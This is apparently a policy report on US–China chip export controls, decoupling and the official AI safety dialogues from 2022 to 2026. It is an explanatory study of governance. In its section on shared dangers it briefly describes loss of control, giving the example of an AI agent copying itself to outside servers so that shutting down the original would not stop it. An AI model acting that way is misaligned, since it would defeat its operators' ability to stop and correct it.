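# Technology decoupling and the prospects for US–China cooperation on AI safety

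## What has been cut off, and what AI safety cooperation could mean

Decoupling is the deliberate reduction of technological and commercial ties between the United States and China. It centres on artificial intelligence (AI) and the advanced chips needed to train and run AI models. Since October 2022 the US government has required licences to sell a growing list of chips, chip-making machines and software to China, and has often refused to grant them. The Chinese government has responded by restricting exports of minerals and magnets that American manufacturers need, and by pushing to replace foreign suppliers.

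During the same period, the two governments have begun to talk about the dangers of AI. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, from Tsinghua University's international-security centre CISS in Beijing, reports that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on the subject. These talks have overlapped with new US chip controls. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November 2026 against Chinese use of American chips in overseas data centres, just as Trump set out to meet Xi in Shenzhen. Three days later, the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*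 (2026). In the same interview, Bessent confirmed that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

The trade conflict may destroy the contact and trust that safety agreements need, or control of scarce technology may provide leverage to obtain and verify such agreements. Which is true depends on what each side can withhold and what kind of cooperation is being considered.

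### The stack and its chokepoints

An AI system depends on layers of products, called the stack: chip-making tools, chips, chip software, cloud services and models. A chokepoint is a step in this supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that a government can deny others access to it.

Chip factories print the finest circuits on silicon using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which draws the pattern with light of very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML builds EUV machines. Japanese and American companies supply much of the other equipment. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists Tokyo Electron in Japan and, in the United States, Lam Research and Applied Materials for process tools, KLA for inspection and Cymer for light sources.

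The chip layer has several chokepoints. The American company Nvidia designs most AI accelerators, the processors that do the arithmetic of training. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of concentration in the supply chain, puts one firm's share of that market at 86 percent. Foundries make chips to other companies' designs, and TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors. TSMC took 72.5 percent of foundry sales across all kinds of chips in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). SMIC, the leading Chinese foundry, had 5.4 percent, though its sales had grown by a fifth in one quarter.

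An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor that feed it data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States share that market, and all three were effectively sold out when the research institute Epoch AI published *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. TSMC does about 90 percent of advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor in one unit.

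*Artificial Intelligence* rates the concentration of these markets on an index where a monopoly scores 10,000. EUV lithography scores about 10,000, advanced packaging 8,100 and HBM 4,174. Cloud services, where the three largest firms hold 63 percent of the market, score only 1,410. The power to deny access is therefore greatest near the bottom of the stack, where markets are most concentrated.

Chip software covers the programs engineers use to design chips, where the American firms Cadence and Synopsys are major suppliers, and the programs that let developers use the chips, above all Nvidia's CUDA platform. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest cloud platforms, which rent out computing power over the internet, while Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent have a substantial presence in China and parts of Asia, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical,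 and Social Transformation* (2026).

Models are the hardest layer to cut off, because Chinese developers build strong ones themselves. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, point to R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that far exceeded what financial analysts had expected of a Chinese firm. DeepSeek trained it on Nvidia H800 chips, which the United States did not restrict until October 2023.

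China holds chokepoints too. It has large capacity to make older generations of chips and to assemble and test chips, and its government controls exports of gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets, which advanced manufacturers elsewhere need.

### How an export control works

An export control is a rule that requires sellers to get a government licence, which is often refused, before selling listed goods, software or services abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the American export controls on chips.

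A company that wants to ship AI accelerators to a data centre in China first checks the product against the Commerce Control List, where codes 3A090 and 4A090 cover advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. BIS decides whether a chip is covered based on its total processing performance and, since October 2023, its performance density, which is total processing performance relative to the chip's area. The company then checks the buyer against the Entity List, which names firms, people and institutions whose activities BIS judges contrary to US national security or foreign policy.

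Equipment that is otherwise free to sell also needs a licence if the buyer will use it to make advanced chips, which BIS defined in October 2022 to include logic chips at or below 16 nanometres. According to Allen and Goldston, American citizens and companies also need a licence to support such production in China, even when no American goods change hands. BIS reviews applications either case by case or with a presumption of denial.

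US law also covers goods made in foreign factories. Under BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024), a foreign-made item falls under US jurisdiction if it is the direct product of specified technology or software, or if it comes from a plant, or a major component of a plant, that is itself such a product. In December 2024 BIS extended its jurisdiction to chip-making machines that contain any integrated circuit of US origin. BIS counts a chip as American if American machines helped make it, so Allen and Goldston conclude that effectively every chip qualifies. They still think the United States needs its allies, because Dutch, Japanese, Korean and Taiwanese firms hold chokepoints that American officials cannot police alone.

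Export controls are weakest after a chip is sold. They depend on someone being able to confirm who is using it, notice when a dealer diverts it through a third country, and stop a barred firm from renting equivalent computing power in the cloud. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the controls themselves provide none of these abilities. The gap matters as much for safety agreements as for trade policy, because a treaty on AI would raise much the same questions about where chips are and what they are doing.

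### Controls and countermeasures, 2022 to 2025

*U.S. Export Controls and China* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) traces the growth of the controls. In October 2022 BIS restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips and the tools for making chips of that class. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which avoided the limit by exchanging data with neighbouring chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. BIS restricted those chips too in October 2023, and Nvidia designed the H20. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the controls and 140 more names to the Entity List. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips and model weights that the Trump administration abandoned in May. That spring the administration also demanded licences for the H20 and for chip-design software, but in August it approved H20 sales in return for 15 percent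 of the proceeds, and in December it opened the way for the H200. China restricted exports of gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets, began an antitrust investigation of Nvidia in December 2024 and an anti-dumping case against American analog chips in September 2025, and raised security concerns about the H20 soon after the US had cleared it for sale. In a direct exchange in July 2025, BIS lifted the licence requirement on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms.

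### The dangers both governments recognise

China and the United States both signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control. Misuse by non-state actors would include a criminal gang using a freely available model to break into a power grid's control system. Chinese officials take this danger seriously enough to have proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools capable of hacking, according to Gulf News' *Beijing hits back at Washington's chip export restrictions*.

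Loss of control means that an autonomous system acts outside its operators' authority and they cannot stop it. For example, an AI agent could copy itself to outside servers, so that switching off the original would not stop it. Scientists from both countries named such autonomous replication as a "red line" in a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings. Military accidents are the third shared danger. A drone's software might mistake a patrol boat for an attacker and fire before any officer reviewed the evidence, leaving two nuclear powers to work out whether the shot was deliberate.

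*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 government and corporate documents from the two countries, each read in its original language, and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. The documents date from April 2024 or earlier, before Trump rescinded President Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety. Shared vocabulary in domestic documents is also weak evidence that either government would accept a constraint for the other's sake, but it does suggest that negotiators could agree on what to discuss.

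### Forms of cooperation, from talking to verified limits

"Cooperation on AI safety" can mean anything from holding meetings to inspecting chip factories. The table lists the main forms in order of how much they require of each government.

| Form | What each side does | Trust | Contact | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking | Exchanges views on risks | Little | Occasional meetings | None |
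| Sharing test methods | Shows how it measures dangerous abilities in models | Some: the methods must not help a rival build those abilities | Regular work between technical staff | None of the models themselves |
| Warning of incidents | Alerts the other to a serious AI event | Considerable: the other side must neither exploit the warning nor take it for a trick | A standing line with named staff at both ends | None, though the receiver will want evidence |
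| Parallel domestic rules | Sets similar rules for its own developers | Moderate: the other side must enforce its rules | Periodic comparison of laws and standards | By each country's own regulators |
| Mutual limits | Promises not to do a named thing | High: a breach could stay hidden | Negotiation of shared definitions | None beyond ordinary intelligence |
| Verified limits | Accepts a limit and lets the other check it | Lower in the rival's good faith, high in the checking method | Continuous, between inspectors and engineers | Extensive: chips, factories, data centres |

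Forms of cooperation that require more trust do not always require more commitment. A warning takes more trust than a domestic rule because it exposes a weakness during a crisis, but it commits a government to less. Governments also need not adopt the forms in this order, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, starts in a similar way, with secure communication channels and exchanges of information. The United States and China then test verification between themselves before other countries join.

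Scientists have gone further than officials in the easier forms of cooperation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries, including on AI safety papers, while contact between the governments has been far more limited. Sharing test methods would draw on those working relationships, but it carries a risk that ordinary talk does not, because a precise test for hacking ability, for example, shows a rival what to aim for. Warnings depend on a working channel between officials, and Trump and Xi agreed to create one in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

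The United States and China can adopt parallel domestic rules without a treaty. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and a Chinese safety standard, TC260-003, both call for developers to tell users about the system they are using. The two countries can still pursue similar aims through different legal methods. Earlier comparisons of their laws describe an American approach that relies on prohibitions and a Chinese one that licenses certain AI systems.

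The United States and China have agreed on only a few mutual limits on AI. Biden and Xi agreed that AI should not control decisions about nuclear weapons, and the Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 extends the idea to other military decisions. Neither has a known means of verification. Limits on the development of AI are a much more distant prospect. In Shenzhen, on the day he met Xi, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of Super Intelligence, his administration's name for advanced AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi has called for international cooperation on AI, but that does not commit China to any particular restraint.

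Verified limits would need the most monitoring and enforcement. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, describes a scheme in which the parties track chips from the factory onward, bar transfers to buyers outside the agreement by default, and halt production at any plant they cannot monitor. The scheme is conceivable because so few companies make advanced chips, memory and lithography machines, which is also what lets Washington deny chips to China.

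### Erosion or leverage

Under the erosion hypothesis, economic conflict weakens the basis for agreement. Controls persuade Chinese leaders that Washington wants to hold their country back, so an American proposal to limit AI looks to them like another control. The controls also push Chinese firms out of shared supply chains. If the hypothesis is right, new restrictions should lead to cancelled meetings, unanswered warnings and less joint research, and cooperation that depends on regular contact should suffer first.

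In early December 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against a "technological iron curtain", according to Gulf News. The newspaper also reported that Alibaba was training its next Qwen model on in-house chips and that DeepSeek was reportedly using Huawei's. Easier deals might still rebuild trust. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, made that case for farm trade in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

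The leverage hypothesis starts from the same chokepoints but predicts the opposite. A government that needs chips, tools or memory has a reason to make concessions for them, and a government that controls their supply can attach conditions, including inspection. China should then offer most where it depends most on foreign suppliers, its offers should follow tighter controls or a credible promise to ease them, and the opportunity should shrink as Chinese chips improve. The software-for-magnets exchange of July 2025 shows that a government can win concessions by granting licences. But the United States obtained magnets with no safety commitment attached, and it was responding to a Chinese chokepoint at the time. The Congressional Research Service also reports that some former US officials object to trading away national security controls for commercial gain, which they say breaks with past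 American practice.

Both hypotheses assume that trade and safety affect each other. They may not if the two governments compartmentalize, negotiating safety separately so that disputes elsewhere do not stop it. In November 2026, a new chip rule came on the 16th and an understanding on military AI on the 19th. This timing fits compartmentalization at least as well as it fits either hypothesis, but it is a single episode, and the understanding required little of either side.

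The clearest test of whether controls do more to erode cooperation or to give Washington leverage would be for Washington to relax one and ask for nothing in return. If erosion is the stronger effect, Chinese officials should become more willing to share tests and send warnings, and if leverage is, they should have less reason to accept limits.

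## How chip controls entered the first government talks on AI

The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, seven months after BIS had restricted Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips. It is hard to tell whether the controls spoiled the meeting, because later accounts differ on what it was about and whom China sent.

### From Woodside to Geneva

At a summit in Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI as part of an effort to repair the wider relationship. This was one of the summit's three main agreements, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024). The others were to restore military-to-military contact and to work on ending Chinese exports of the chemicals used to make fentanyl. China had suspended much of its military contact with the US in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi,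 then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

In April 2024 US Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi agreed in Beijing to hold the first formal talks on AI, according to BusinessLIVE's *US, China to discuss AI risks* (2024). American officials stressed beforehand that Washington's policies would not be up for negotiation. One told the South China Morning Post that the two sides would exchange views on technical risks without seeking particular results, as Han reported in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’* (2024).

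The two governments announced slightly different agendas. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), issued the day before the meeting, listed only one subject, how each government understands and addresses the risks of advanced AI systems. The Chinese foreign ministry listed technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). The ministry said both sides had agreed to this wording, which allowed either of them to raise a grievance.

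### Who went, and what the meeting was about

Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council (NSC), and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American team. They brought staff from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Commerce includes both BIS and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which works on AI testing. The White House did not specify which of the two took part.

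Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. Several later accounts describe his team as almost entirely diplomats. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, contrasts leading American technical experts with Chinese diplomats who complained about chip controls. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, calls the Chinese participants "foreign policy experts". Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, has said that Beijing sent its foreign ministry instead of a technical agency, according to The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*.

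The attendance lists contradict the strong form of this claim. A second White House statement, on 15 May, named China's Ministry of Science and Technology, its economic planning commission, its internet regulator and its industry and information technology ministry among the participants, along with the foreign ministry and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The Chinese foreign ministry gave the same list. American officials had no obvious reason to make the Chinese team look more expert than it was, so the official accounts are better evidence of who attended than recollections published two years later.

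The critics have a stronger case about who was in charge. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, pointed out soon after the meeting that the foreign ministry's arms control department normally handles negotiations on global AI governance. Beijing had instead chosen the department that manages relations with the United States, much as it had handled climate talks. The lists also do not show whether the ministries sent specialists or how much any specialists spoke. McGuire led US–China AI policy at the NSC under Biden, which gives his description of the conversation some weight, though he uses it to argue for tighter controls.

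Accounts also differ on what the Geneva talks covered. MacCarthy and Schonander say in both *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026) and *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) that the talks focused on military applications of AI. Yet neither delegation list includes a defence ministry, and neither government's announcement mentions weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander's claim may come from the meeting's background. They trace Geneva partly to Track II talks, unofficial meetings between experts, that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's CISS had held since 2019 on AI in national security. At the time, American officials were also urging China to join a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons, according to Table.Media's *AI dialogue* (2024). Military questions may have come up, but McGuire and Singer's account is better sourced.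 They say the American side came to discuss the gravest risks from advanced models.

### Two official accounts

Each government published its own summary on 15 May. The White House called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said that the two sides had exchanged views on AI safety and risk management. It also said that the United States had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The summary gives no examples of misuse, but Geopolitechs took this as a reference to surveillance, disinformation and human rights.

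The Chinese foreign ministry described the exchange as in-depth, professional and constructive. It called for the United Nations to be the main channel for global AI governance and objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. State media translated this objection differently. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) translates it as "a firm stance regarding US restrictions and suppression", while CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) translates it as a "solemn position" on "restrictions and repression".

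The American summary of the talks left out China's complaint about export controls, and the Chinese summary left out the American complaint about misuse. Neither government announced a joint project or a date for another meeting. Geopolitechs called the talks a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue" but considered it a success that the two sides could sit down calmly.

### The missing second round and China's suspensions

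US National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan met Wang Yi near Beijing on 27 and 28 August 2024, and they agreed to hold a second round of the AI dialogue "at an appropriate time", according to Xinhua (2024). All the chip controls were still in force at the time. Biden had less than five months left in office, and the two governments did not hold the second round before he left.

China's agreement is more striking because it had suspended a different set of talks a month earlier. In July 2024 its foreign ministry announced that it had halted consultations with the United States on nuclear arms control and non-proliferation, and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. China had cut contact on a larger scale in August 2022, after Pelosi's visit, when it suspended military and law enforcement dialogues and climate talks, as the former American diplomat Jay Kimmel recounts. He also describes major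 pullbacks after NATO bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001.

Chinese leaders, then, are willing to stop talks on one subject to protest about another, even when the talks they stop matter to China too. But chip controls did not cause any of these breaks. The 2022 and 2024 suspensions were both over Taiwan, and the first came two months before BIS issued its first broad restrictions on advanced chips. China was also selective about which talks it stopped. In the summer of 2024 it cut off nuclear talks, where the United States was pressing it about its growing arsenal, but kept the AI channel open.

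This makes AI talks vulnerable to events unrelated to AI or trade. In *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from the Singapore institute RSIS, Manoj Harjani argued that a dialogue on AI cannot be fully separated from the broader state of relations. Events in the summer of 2024 suggest that partial separation is possible, at least while a government finds the channel useful.

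### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met for the last time at the Asia-Pacific summit in Lima in November 2024, where they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first time the two countries' leaders had formally agreed that AI should not make decisions on nuclear strikes, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The United States had made the commitment for itself in 2022, and a State Department official had publicly urged China to match it in May 2024, the month of the Geneva talks, as RSIS reported.

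The narrow topic helps explain the result. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that neither government made its restraint depend on the other's. Each thought it wise to keep humans in charge of its own nuclear weapons, and the diplomats negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement. The pledge also did not restrict China's AI industry. A country can keep an officer in the chain of command however many advanced chips it has, so export controls did not affect whether China could comply. Neither side asked for inspections, so the agreement did not raise the problem of trust that a limit on training models would raise.

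Experienced negotiators hold a similar view. Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China to rate twelve possible AI safety topics. They gave only two a better than 50 percent chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. Six people involved in unofficial AI safety talks were more optimistic about nearly every topic. The samples are tiny and drawn largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but the gap suggests that enthusiasm in unofficial meetings may not carry over to governments.

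The Lima statement is evidence that the two governments can agree on something while the chip dispute continues. Washington had not eased the controls beforehand, and BIS added high-bandwidth memory to them the following month. The statement is weak evidence about harder agreements, because neither side had to change what it was doing. McGuire thinks nuclear weapons are probably "a class of one", because he sees no other military use where the two governments would willingly give up the advantages of AI. The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026, as Bessent described it, reaches beyond nuclear weapons, which counts against his prediction if it is read literally. But the understanding may still fit his reasoning, since keeping a person involved in a military decision need not mean giving up much of what AI offers.

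### The gap in 2025

No official AI dialogue took place in 2025. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's CISS wrote in September 2026 that the two countries had held no formal talks on AI for two years, in an article published by the centre, *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026) ("China and the US should jointly advance AI safety"). The American outlet Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, likewise described the talks planned for September 2026 as the first official AI dialogue under Trump.

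Washington's priorities probably explain more of the gap in the safety dialogue than any Chinese refusal. Geopolitechs reports that many people expected the new administration to restart the dialogue, but that it stayed lukewarm while negotiators concentrated on chip controls and limits on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. In 2024 Harjani had warned that a Trump administration might suspend the AI talks altogether. In 2025 officials of the two countries bargained over technology, including the exchange of chip-design software for magnets. China could now pursue its complaint from Geneva in official talks, while the American concern about advanced models could be raised only in unofficial meetings.

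Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume an official dialogue. MacCarthy and Schonander say the turning point was Anthropic's announcement a month earlier that it would not publicly release its model Claude Mythos, which had found unknown flaws in software. If they are right, fear of a new capability led the two governments back to talks. But Washington had also opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in December 2025, so easier trade may also have contributed.

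### Three ways a trade restriction can obstruct talks

A trade restriction can take up time in talks between governments, lead one government to refuse talks until it is lifted, or be taken as a sign that the other government means harm. The Geneva talks and their aftermath provide different evidence about each of these effects.

The best-documented way chip controls entered the talks was as an agenda item. The Chinese side raised American restrictions in Geneva and said so in public. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the discussion drifted into politics and trade because the delegations did not match. The complaint cannot have prevented an agreement, since American officials had said beforehand that they were not seeking one. It more plausibly displaced the technical conversation that the American team had prepared for.

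One remedy is to discuss chip controls outside the safety talks. McGuire, who wants much tighter controls, and MacCarthy and Schonander, who want modest technical exchanges, all advise keeping export controls out of the safety dialogue. Kimmel notes that economic channels already deal with them. But in 2025 officials had a separate place to argue about chips and still held no safety talks, so separating the two issues is not enough without a government that wants those talks.

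The Chinese foreign ministry's summary of the Geneva talks, dated 15 May 2024, describes both sides presenting their views on AI risk and then reports China's objection to US chip controls. It is the earliest published source behind a harsher version of the story, in which Chinese officials would not discuss safety until the United States lifted the controls. Two years later, as Trump prepared to visit Beijing, McGuire wrote that Chinese diplomats had complained about the controls, and Singer wrote that they were "motivated to lift" them. Neither describes a refusal to talk.

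Singer mentions that a "chips for safety" bargain, in which the United States would ease chip controls and China would accept AI safety commitments, was rejected in 2024. He does not identify who proposed it or whether it came up in Geneva. Even if Chinese officials proposed it there, they would have been asking for eased controls as a condition for making commitments, not for holding talks.

China's later actions also suggest that it had not set a precondition. In August 2024 it agreed to a second round, and in November it affirmed the nuclear statement, with the controls in place both times. McGuire expects Beijing to negotiate in bad faith but writes that it has long sought a dialogue on AI safety. The clearest public condition before Geneva came from the United States, which said its policies were not open to negotiation. The phrase "at an appropriate time" is vague enough to cover an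 unstated Chinese condition, so the record does not rule one out, but there is little evidence for it.

Chip controls can also do damage outside the meeting, when one side takes them as evidence of hostile intent and becomes suspicious of the other's proposals. The day after the Geneva talks, Global Times quoted Li Haidong of China Foreign Affairs University, who said that the United States tends to weaponize AI to keep its advantage and suppress China's development. The newspaper is state-run and had reason to present China as the reasonable party. By 2026, the safety talks themselves had drawn similar suspicion. According to a column in Jewish World Review, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with ties to the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that the talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise.

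If Chinese officials share that view, they should be willing to attend meetings and endorse principles but unwilling to accept limits on their models or chips, and that is how they have behaved. But they might have done the same without export controls, because a country that is behind has its own reasons to reject limits that would keep it there. Kimmel compares China's position on AI with its nuclear policy, where it appears to be building towards parity instead of negotiating from a weaker position. According to McGuire, prominent strategists in the Chinese military see arms control as a "struggle" in which the strongest countries try to keep their lead. He treats this scepticism as longstanding, so the chip controls may have reinforced it more than they created it.

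Controls feed American suspicion too. McGuire believes that Beijing sees safety dialogues as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. As long as the United States withholds chips that China wants, American officials can read almost any Chinese offer on safety, even a sincere one, as an attempt to get them. MacCarthy and Schonander warn of similar suspicion on the Chinese side. They advise American negotiators not to use the talks to press China to restrict its models, almost all of which are open source, because Chinese officials would see this as a backdoor attempt to hold back the country's AI industry.

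## The AI dialogue held inside the trade negotiations

Treasury Secretary Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who also negotiate over tariffs and rare earths, lead the official AI dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to start in May 2026. Diplomats and White House security staff had led the Geneva talks two years earlier. The first session of the new dialogue took place during a round of trade talks. Having the same officials lead both makes it hard to follow the advice of McGuire, Kimmel and others to keep chip controls out of the safety talks.

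### A dialogue that only Beijing announced

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and that their governments would start a formal dialogue on governing it (South China Morning Post, 2026).

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), a fact sheet on the summit dated 17 May, contains no reference to AI. Its "cornerstone" is a pair of new bodies, a Board of Trade to manage commerce in non-sensitive goods and a Board of Investment. The rest covers foreign policy, a Chinese promise to address American concerns about rare earth shortages, and purchases, including 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year of farm goods.

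The omission is only weak evidence that Washington was reluctant, because the fact sheet promoted gains for American workers, farmers and companies, and a discussion of AI risks would have fit poorly there. But Chinese officials had committed themselves publicly and American officials had not, so Washington could have dropped the idea with little consequence. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written that summer, treats the difference as an early sign that the two governments were not equally prepared.

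Chinese commentary on the plan was mixed. Ten days after the summit, a commentary from Fudan University (2026) said the meeting had helped make the two governments' discussion of AI more pragmatic. On 1 June the Communist Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, published a commentary that opened warmly but, according to Trivium China's policy briefing *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026), attached conditions. Chinese officials nonetheless attended the first session in September while the American chip controls were still in force, so lifting them cannot have been a condition for attending.

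By the time Reuters reported the plan on 21 July, Chinese commentators were debating why Washington wanted the talks. Asia Times (2026) describes a common view in state media that the Trump administration feared losing its lead, especially after China signed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference that month. The same commentators expected more American controls, which they thought would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. If Chinese negotiators share that view, the controls give Washington less leverage than it may think, because China would see little reason to make concessions to have them removed.

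### One item on a trade agenda

Bessent, He and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met in New York on 20 September for the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report carried by China Daily, covers the trade talks first and then mentions AI in a single sentence. On 24 September a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman, He Yadong, described the discussion as the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

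Neither report names a technical specialist or identifies the AI risks discussed. The Geneva talks had included the Chinese ministries for science, industry and the internet, but the only officials named as taking part in the New York talks were the trade negotiators.

The same round dealt with reciprocal tariff cuts, the two new boards and an extension of the 2025 Kuala Lumpur arrangement, the basis of the trade truce. Under the truce, each government holds back some of its tariffs and export restrictions. It now runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times. The AI dialogue has therefore shared negotiators and meetings with a temporary trade agreement since its first session.

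### Two texts and two names

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its fact sheet on the evening of the 25th, and Xinhua published the Chinese version the next day. The table compares the fact sheet's AI passage, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with the wording of Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

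| Point | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI)" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agreed to establish" it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits" |
| Next meeting | An "exchange" by November 2026 | A "round" in November |
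| Incidents | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI-related incidents" |

The two versions are similar enough to suggest that officials had agreed on the substance. The American text calls the November meeting the "next exchange", so Washington evidently counted New York as the first. Neither text specifies which risks the dialogue will cover, which agencies will attend or what it should produce.

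The most visible difference is the name. On 22 September, Trump announced that his administration would call AI "super intelligence" in official communications, because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. The White House then said that the two presidents had agreed to use the new term. After his talks with Xi, Trump wrote that the Chinese leader "seemed to like" it. China has neither confirmed nor denied this, according to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*.

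The Chinese foreign ministry responded carefully, saying that China respects the American choice of term and that the parties could seek consensus as the technology develops, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). This did not commit China to adopting the term, and Xinhua continued to use "artificial intelligence".

The disagreement over terms could affect what the dialogue covers. Specialists usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems that far exceed human abilities, while the Trump administration uses it for AI as a whole. An American official could use the term for an ordinary hacking tool, and a Chinese counterpart could take it to mean something much rarer. An agreed definition could prevent that confusion, but neither September text contains one.

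The presidents also disagreed about how much to restrain AI. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. These positions are compatible as long as the two sides only exchange views, but they would be harder to reconcile if one side proposed a limit.

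Xinhua listed eight outcomes of the summit, including AI, Iran, military contacts and the $30 billion tariff cut, according to NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks*. CBS News reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which could give them a way to communicate about AI accidents involving weapons without going through the trade negotiators.

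### The speech, the curbs and Shenzhen

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared dangers and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of them. He also said Washington wanted to "de-risk, not to decouple", and warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

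Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to American chips in overseas data centres. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the department led by Bessent, the American sponsor of the safety dialogue, had helped to draft the restrictions. Chinese officials would most want to complain about these restrictions in the dialogue.

Meanwhile, spying allegations involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had made chip sales to China much harder to defend politically in the United States. The Chinese foreign ministry called the allegations a smear. Bessent had spoken of differences between the Treasury and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions. After Shenzhen he played down those differences and said that remote access to chips had been curtailed, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve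 humans, Bessent says* (2026).

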